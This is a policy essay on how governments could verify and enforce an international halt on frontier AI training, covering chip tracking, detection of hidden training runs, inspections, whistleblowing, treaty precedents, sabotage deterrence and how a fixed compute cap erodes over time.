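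The smallest cluster worth declaring depends mainly on how strict the training limit is. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, four proposals set absolute limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take about 79,000 H100s and 79 MW of power, which would be hard to hide. But that limit might not stop today's frontier developers. Fithian's estimate suggests that training GPT-6 Astra took 100,000 chips about five months. If those chips performed like H100s, the run would have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the limit.

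A limit of 10²⁶ operations would forbid another training run of that size. Breaking it within a year would take about 7,900 chips, close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, so it would be far easier to check than the MIRI limit. But it would allow models trained with up to 100 times as much computing power as the MIRI limit does, and those models would become more capable as algorithms improved.

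### Counting chips from the factory

Governments would start with new chips, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Under the system described in *How to Catch a GPU*, inspectors would follow every chip through testing and packaging until someone installed it in a monitored building. This would require new laws but no new technology. The paper does not assess whether companies and governments would accept the system.

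Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. Even a census that found 99.9% of the chips might not be enough, because it would miss about 20,000. If those performed like H100s, someone who brought them together could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half.

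Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip can be no more than 1,000 km from the server. Each chip can prove its identity with a secret key built into it, and manufacturers could add the location check through a software update. In March 2026, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Such a check could expose smuggling, but it would not show what a chip is being used for.

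### Locating data centres

The owners of large clusters would declare them, and other governments would compare the declarations with what they could see for themselves. Satellites are good at finding the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four of them.

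The cooling equipment for a 1,000-chip cluster looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a 100-chip cluster fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A steady load of 10 MW stands out in electricity records, but factories and cryptocurrency miners also use power around the clock. US officials have identified 137 large mining sites.

Inspectors could visit the large sites. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount. It put the number above 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000. Most of those have nothing to do with AI, but ruling them all out would take a much larger inspectorate than watching a few hundred sites.

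### Confirming what declared chips are doing

Running an existing model would remain legal under most proposals, so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training. Yonadav Shavit made the first detailed proposal for this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, which inspectors could check later. Developers would keep enough records of each training run to prove how it produced those weights, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to test the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

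Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of the chips in a data centre were doing forbidden work, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Shavit's design was more a research agenda than a finished system, because it relied on proofs of training that nobody had perfected and on tamper-proof chip software.

Two large studies developed these ideas in 2025. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually reveal a violation without the others:

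- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

Only the last three are ready to use, and Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work. They expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one caught it would be about 94% (1 − 0.4³). But the layers may fail together, because a government that can silence its scientists may also be good at misleading foreign intelligence services.

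The study covers only runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s working for three months would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the MIRI limit. A country could therefore break a strict treaty with a run too small for these methods, which suit a looser limit better.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from Oxford, conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that governments could do so after five years of serious effort. They made the problem deliberately hard by assuming that developers can train a model across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that even secret government uses fall under the rules. Their system would work as follows:

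1. Trusted hardware converts a cluster's code and data into short strings called cryptographic commitments. A commitment does not reveal the data, but it later allows someone to confirm that the data has not changed.
2. The operator sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the rival countries have built and secured together.
3. Computers there check the data against the commitments and test whether the work followed the rules.
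4. Inspectors receive the result but never see the data.

Some leading chips have a feature called confidential computing, which could produce the commitments. Each country would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Separate recording devices on the network would avoid this problem, because engineers could make them with older technology that both sides can inspect. Harack and colleagues think that several months of focused work might be enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a recorder, but nobody has shown that it works on a large cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such methods as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice", which still seems right.

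### What the hardware tests found

Researchers have made the most progress with sensors. During training, a chip regularly stops processing data to update the model's parameters, which changes its power use in a recognisable rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recognised training about 98% of the time from measurements that chips already report. Detection fell to 43% against the most effective disguise they tried. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so an inspector could not rely on them alone.

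An outside sensor avoids that weakness. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test with a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished between training a model, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

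They then disguised training in four ways. The improved program still caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. A 29-day run on 1,000 H100s would therefore take 40 to 94 days, which would give inspectors more time to find it.

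*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 24 November 2026) describes a different method, tested on an H200. The program learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else, so inspectors would not have to predict every disguise. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

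At that rate, a real data centre with a sensor on each of 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could follow up fewer of them by investigating only when many sensors go off together, as they would during a large training run, but nobody has tested this.

Kimpson also found that the method depends on an honest and complete recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves something out or includes forbidden work, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training on the chip, but this exposes only some of the failures. He used one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters, and he did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. His results and those of Gargiulo and Kulp are good evidence that training leaves a physical trace, but much weaker evidence that a sensor would detect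 training that a hostile government was trying to hide.

Both methods need someone to attach and guard the sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead models what a verifier could learn from one electricity meter for a whole data centre. This would be much less intrusive, but the verifier would have to distinguish a large training run's power use from that of many smaller jobs.

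### Human inspectors instead of new devices

The strongest argument against waiting for better technology comes from Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, who propose in AI Frontiers to place American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies. The inspectors would have access to offices, internal messages, code and computer logs. They could question employees and use AI to search the records. They could start with the computing jobs that use the most power and check whether those jobs are meant to improve AI.

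Companies already keep most of these records, so this could begin far sooner than a system of neutral data centres. It also suits rules that sensors cannot check, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research unsupervised. American nuclear regulators have kept permanent inspectors at power plants since 1978. The evaluators Anthropic admitted in October have some of the same access, though they are not accountable to any government.

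Choussat and Khoja would rely on chip records, satellite images and electricity use to find secret projects outside those companies. Their plan is therefore strong where the laboratories are known and the forbidden runs are large, but like every other plan, it has difficulty with small clusters.

### Looking for undeclared chips

A hidden cluster can produce a frontier model only if it is large, runs for a long time or uses very efficient algorithms. In Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues concede that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect, but point out that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

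The difficult cases lie between those extremes. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders can usually find 10,000 H100s in one place if nobody tries to hide them. If somebody does, outsiders cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Intelligence agencies may do better, since the estimate rests on public research. Several small clusters that train one model together would be even harder to find. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic between them, but a skilled opponent might still avoid detection.

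Checks on training are much easier to design than checks on the use of a finished model, but they must be in place before anyone trains the model. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove it.

### Research that needs few chips

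Limits on research are hard to verify because much of it needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s can do that much work in less than four days, and the MIRI draft would not require anyone to report it.

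Some methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to test its discoveries. Inspectors could also check the code of every training run on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. The group could not then use its discoveries on those clusters, which would hold most of the world's chips.

Watching people may be more effective than watching small clusters. Scher estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, read what they publish and notice if many of them disappeared from public work. This advantage would shrink as AI did more of the research, because a group with a copy of the model would need only chips, and governments would have no researchers to watch. Of the 28 methods Scher lists, he considers whistleblowing and intelligence work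 the most useful against secret projects.

### Protecting people who report breaches

Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and it can reveal a project's purpose, which satellite images cannot show. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, lets whistleblowers report anonymously and gives them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could copy this model and offer asylum to people who report their own governments, and to their families. California's SB 53 already protects some laboratory employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but it does not protect engineers working in China.

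The more people know about a forbidden training run, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 500 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). With ten people, it is less than 10%. In practice, their decisions are not independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and one arrest could frighten everyone else into silence.

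### Inspection against secrecy

Giving inspectors more access can also reveal more to rivals. Companies want to protect their weights and training methods, and governments want to protect military plans. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between inspection and secrecy as the main political obstacle to some agreements. Their neutral data centre is meant to reduce it by letting inspectors learn only whether the work was legal.

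Choussat and Khoja argue in AI Frontiers that losing commercial secrets to inspectors would be acceptable, because employees change jobs, companies share discoveries widely among their staff, and spies can probably steal the rest. If so, inspection would expose little that could not leak anyway. But stealing secrets takes effort and may fail, whereas an inspector with access to a company's code could pass on most of its methods at once. Inspectors would also learn how the company guards its weights, which could make the weights easier to steal. Such a theft would be one of the irreversible steps that the halt is supposed to prevent. Keeping inspectors away from the weights and limiting what they may copy or take home would reduce the danger.

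Military sites are the hardest case. A government may hold many AI chips in secret buildings and refuse to admit foreigners, even if it is obeying the rules. Its rivals then cannot tell whether it is hiding forbidden work or ordinary military secrets. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors could visit the chips without seeing the rest. They also suggest research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could approve before an army moved them to a secret location. Both proposals are still only ideas. An agreement could exempt a fixed number of military chips, but 1,000 exempt H100s could reach the MIRI limit every 29 days.

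Governments could start work on these problems before they agree to any halt. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Both sides could test sensors on a few ordinary chips without revealing anything valuable.

### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, shows the risk of leaving out verification. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but no inspectors check that they comply. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and considered them of little military use, so it thought it had little to lose if others cheated.

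Soviet leaders greatly expanded their programme soon after signing. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian work on medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The American government did not, but it had no right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

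The outside world learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. If 30,000 people each had even a one in 10,000 chance of speaking out, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would. It still took about 15 years, because the Soviet state controlled its borders and punished disclosure severely. Whistleblowers may be similarly slow to expose a secret AI project in a closed country, and a forbidden training run takes only months, so it could finish before anyone reveals it.

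Inspections might also have reassured the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later said he had believed the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. He changed his mind after he visited American sites in 1991 and found that it had ended.

A large AI training run would be easier to detect than the Soviet bioweapons programme, because it needs rare chips and a lot of electricity, while a bioweapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Research on algorithms is more like the Soviet programme, because harmless and forbidden work use the same equipment and leave few physical traces.

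Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and work on defences against biological weapons. Opponents of AI inspections can make both arguments. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes inspections, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. No member has ever used its right to demand an inspection of a suspected site, perhaps because the demand would amount to a public accusation.

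## Responding to violations

Inspectors can report a forbidden training run, but only governments can make a state stop it. Their options range from a private question to an air strike, and how quickly they respond matters as much as how severely. The middle of Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training time is about five months. If a frontier model takes that long to train and inspectors notice after two months, governments have three months to stop the run before it finishes.

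| Response | Who can apply it | How fast it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any member of the agreement | Days to weeks | The violator keeps training while it talks |
| Public finding | The treaty's technical body, or any government with evidence | Months, or years if members disagree | It exposes intelligence sources |
| Loss of rented computing | Governments with authority over cloud companies | Hours to days | Harmless customers lose service too |
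| Loss of new chips | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Months to years | The violator builds its own industry or retaliates |
| Trade sanctions | Large economies | Months to years | They hurt the countries that impose them |
| Sabotage | A few states with skilled agents and hackers | Days, after long preparation | It only delays the project, or provokes a counterattack |
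| Force | Major military powers | Hours to days | War, possibly nuclear |

Governments have good reason to start with consultation, because sensors raise false alarms and a laboratory may break a rule without its government's knowledge. A treaty could set a deadline for consultation, after which the suspected government must either open the site to inspectors or switch off the chips.

A formal finding of a violation can take far longer than a training run. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret uranium enrichment plant in August 2002. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to avoid some of this delay. The lifted UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member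 could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025. An AI treaty could similarly make the first penalties automatic, although the United States and China would be reluctant to accept penalties they could not block.

### Chips as a lever

Cutting off chips is the penalty best suited to AI, because so few companies can supply them. Most of these companies are in countries allied with the United States or dependent on its protection. The US government can also apply its export rules to foreign products made with American technology.

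Anyone who cut off China's chip supply to enforce a halt would have to expect China to restrict rare earths in return. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in magnets and chip-making equipment. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign products that contain even small amounts of them. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

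The United States restricts chip sales to China to keep its lead, not to enforce a halt. By December 2026 the results were mixed. The best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy was Nvidia's H200, and only with a licence. The Straits Times reports that Bessent, defending his own government's policy, said in November that they had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind". But the controls had not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* put them only about six months behind in 2025.

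Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips under the controls could apparently rent them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The US Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November 2026 to close this loophole.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in other countries under US arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to about 750 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote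 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil also need licences. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre will not identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

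At the realistic speed used earlier, 750 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only 39 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. The threshold would therefore suit a loose halt much better than a strict one. It counts linked data centres together, but a customer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and secretly train one model across them. Those 7,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 14 months, possibly without any of the ten operators knowing.

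The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that export rules did not cover computing sold as a service, and had asked Congress for a law expanding its powers. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also list the new curbs among the strains on relations between Washington and Beijing.

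Stopping chip rentals to enforce a halt also gives up a way to penalize companies quickly. A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, but a seller cannot take back a chip. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad are therefore more exposed to a sudden penalty than those that own their chips.

Withholding chips deters a violation only if a country that complies can get them. If the United States denies China its best chips whether or not China complies, it has little left to withhold as a penalty. To enforce an agreement with export controls, it would have to offer China better access in return for compliance, which would reduce the American lead that the controls are meant to preserve.

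Domestic chip production further weakens an embargo. Suppose a country needs 100,000 more chips for a forbidden run. An embargo delays the run by five years if the country's own factories make 20,000 chips a year, but by only 15 months if they make 80,000. Each new restriction gives China another reason to expand its factories, so export controls that Washington uses to compete today may be much less effective when they are needed to enforce a halt.

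### Deterrence by sabotage

An embargo does little against a state that already has enough chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would attack such a state's AI project before it could succeed. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

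Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate others through AI would face escalating responses from its rivals. They would begin with spying, then covertly damage training runs. If that failed, they could openly hack data centres or their power supply, bomb the data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Knowing this, governments would avoid the projects most likely to provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance.

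States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on the German nuclear programme in the Second World War, and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. None of the targeted states could do the same to its attackers, whereas under MAIM the United States and China could each sabotage the other's projects.

Nuclear deterrence works differently, because it relies on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for how large the prize *V* must be before a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile:

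*V* = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π,

where *I* is the cost of the strike, *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons first. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth 102 when π is 50%, and 910 when π is 10%. A state that built superintelligence first might fear no retaliation at all, so the threat of punishment afterwards would not restrain it.

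Wildeford and Delaney make this contrast central to their critique, and add that a victim might not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because the attack stops the project before it succeeds. This answers the nuclear comparison well, but it means MAIM works only if rivals notice the project in time and can stop it.

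### Seeing a rival's progress

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully autonomous AI research by a huge fleet of AIs as a clear reason to attack. They say that, by most projections, such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to react. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that the process could be too fast for outsiders to notice and respond to. It also warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

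The rapid rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research illustrates the problem, because no single month gave a rival an obvious reason to act. Outsiders know about the rise only because Anthropic published it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line need not be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat. However, both sides can see when a power grid fails, whereas they may disagree for months about whether AI research has become autonomous.

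Even a government with good intelligence on a rival's AI project may misjudge the danger. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, expects China to be able to follow technical work inside US projects. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so they might see a dangerous project and not fear it. Governments could also fear a project that is not dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Even unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

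MAIM's supporters hope that threats will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

### Stopping the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would work because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, laboratories have poor security, and their chip supply is fragile. MIRI expects sabotage only to delay a project. Developers watch training closely and can restore a saved version of the model if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11% of the chips in a five-month training run, the run would take about 19 days longer.

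Sabotage that only delays a project may not deter a state from pursuing it. If success is worth *W* to the state and the project costs *C*, the project is a bad bet only if sabotage has more than a 1 − *C*/*W* chance of stopping it. That chance must exceed 90% if success is worth ten times the cost, and 99% if it is worth a hundred times the cost. MIRI notes that cautious leaders might give up sooner, but that fear of a rival could make them accept more risk. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state that carried on would still have to spend money protecting its project and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

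Physical attacks do more lasting damage. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. These outages lasted longer than a frontier training run, and AI data centres are usually larger and easier to hit than these sites.

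However, Amazon told customers to move their data elsewhere, and a superpower could also move its AI project. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. An attack would also have to come before training ended, because the finished model could run on a few chips somewhere else.

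### Keeping escalation within bounds

Sabotage is supposed to be a limited alternative to war, but the victim decides how to respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage would not be credible.

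The strikes in the Gulf show how easily an attack on a data centre can disrupt civilian services. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service lost access to their systems. Iran said it had chosen the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there. Because the strikes took place during a war, they are weak evidence of whether a similar strike in peacetime would start one.

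Better defences for AI projects could make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer deterrence to racing, warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

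Few governments would willingly leave such valuable infrastructure open to attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for example, recommends that the United States publicly commit to responses, such as sanctions, if anyone attacks its AI infrastructure. If it did, Chinese sabotage of an American project would trigger those responses, even if China were enforcing a halt that both countries had signed.

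Mazarr prefers to reduce the temptation to attack. He and two RAND colleagues had warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, so that no single moment would justify a strike. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in development, and make their societies and data centres more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and aims to avoid disrupting American progress.

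Hendrycks and Khoja say the race itself creates the danger of attack, and that MAIM makes that danger more predictable. Mazarr's plan may be the safer way to manage a race, but it would make a halt harder to enforce, because hiding and dispersing data centres to protect them from attack also makes violations harder for inspectors to find.

A threat of sabotage would be more useful for enforcing a treaty than as a substitute for one. A treaty could set limits that inspectors can check, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a ban on undeclared clusters of chips. MIRI likewise suggests setting red lines earlier, at chip production and large concentrations of computing power, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that members of such an agreement should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Clearer limits would reduce the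 chance of bombing one by mistake, but not the danger of retaliation.

### A company protected by its government

A government may shield a company that breaks the halt, because it depends on the company's technology or denies that a violation took place. Domestic prison terms and fines are then of little use, since the government refuses to impose them. International law does not automatically hold a state responsible for a private company's actions. A treaty therefore has to make the state's failure to stop the company a breach in its own right, as the MIRI draft does.

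Other governments can penalise the company directly if it depends on their suppliers. This can work quickly, but leaders may agree to lift the penalty. In April 2018 the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE said its main operations had stopped. Xi then raised the case with Trump, who lifted the ban that summer after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine.

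Huawei was harder to stop. The United States blacklisted the company in 2019, but in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. A laboratory that can buy from domestic chip makers would have similar protection from a blacklisting.

An American laboratory would be even harder for other countries to punish. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips or equipment, but both depend on the United States for their security. China could restrict rare earths, which would harm many companies that had done nothing wrong. It could also sabotage the laboratory, but the US government would probably treat sabotage on American soil as an attack on the country. If the US government protected the violator, the other members' most realistic response might be to suspend their own obligations, which would end the halt.

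### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how a treaty can pressure countries to join without threatening force. Its members agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They also agreed to stop importing these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that wanted to sell such products abroad had a strong reason to join.

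Poorer countries had other reasons to hesitate. They had caused little of the damage and wanted cheap refrigeration. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members also created a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to safer chemicals. They budgeted $160 million for its first three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

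The members also dealt with breaches without a crisis. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline. Other countries helped pay to close its factories, Russia accepted limits on its exports, and production ended in 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where companies were using it illegally to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell sharply. Consultation and a public finding were enough because the government had little to gain from protecting a few foam makers.

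A halt on AI would lack several of these advantages:

- Industry had substitutes for CFCs, and large producers such as DuPont expected to sell them. No substitute would give a laboratory what it hopes to gain from superintelligence.
- CFCs leave traces in the air that anyone can measure, so an illegal producer could not hide its emissions behind a border.
- One cheat could delay the ozone layer's recovery but not ruin it. A single forbidden AI project might cause irreversible harm before penalties took effect.
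- The costs of switching were small enough for rich countries to cover. No fund could compensate the United States or China for giving up what each believes is a decisive advantage.

The protocol is therefore a better model for countries that might host a violator than for the two that lead AI development. Members of a halt could sell AI chips only to each other, as in the MIRI draft. They could also offer poorer members cheap access to existing models and help with inspections. Malaysia, for example, depends on foreign suppliers for the chips in its data centres. In November 2026, shortly before the American rule on remote access appeared, its trade minister said that the country's data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

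## Keeping a halt in force and ending it

A fixed limit on training compute slowly becomes less effective as training methods improve, even if nobody breaks the halt. Governments therefore have limited time to decide how to end the halt, and would do better to agree on the conditions before it starts.

### How a fixed cap weakens

Suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, as the MIRI draft would. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a run at the cap will match a run of *C* operations that used the original methods after

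*t* = ln(*C* / 10²⁴) / ln *g* years.

The table applies this formula to training runs the size of GPT-4's (about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Grok 4's (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP). xAI released Grok 4 in 2025.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to match a run of GPT-4's size | Years to match a run of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| 3 times | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The models in the table only indicate the sizes of training runs. OpenAI trained the original GPT-4 with 2022 methods, and four years of threefold annual efficiency gains would cut the compute required by a factor of 81, to about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer could therefore probably match the original GPT-4 on the first day of the halt.

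The whole range in the table lies within the uncertainty of a single study. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold per year. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from about 6.3-fold down to 1.8-fold per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its own estimates by looking for models that reached an earlier level of capability with less compute than any before them. It fits a trend to as few as three such models, so one unusual model could change the result considerably.

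These estimates come from years in which computing budgets grew quickly, and a halt might slow the gains by ending that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growing compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the progress. It attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to developers replacing an older type of network with the transformer and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more in larger runs, so developers under a fixed cap would benefit less from discoveries of this kind. If a halt made each year's progress take two years, every time in the table would double.

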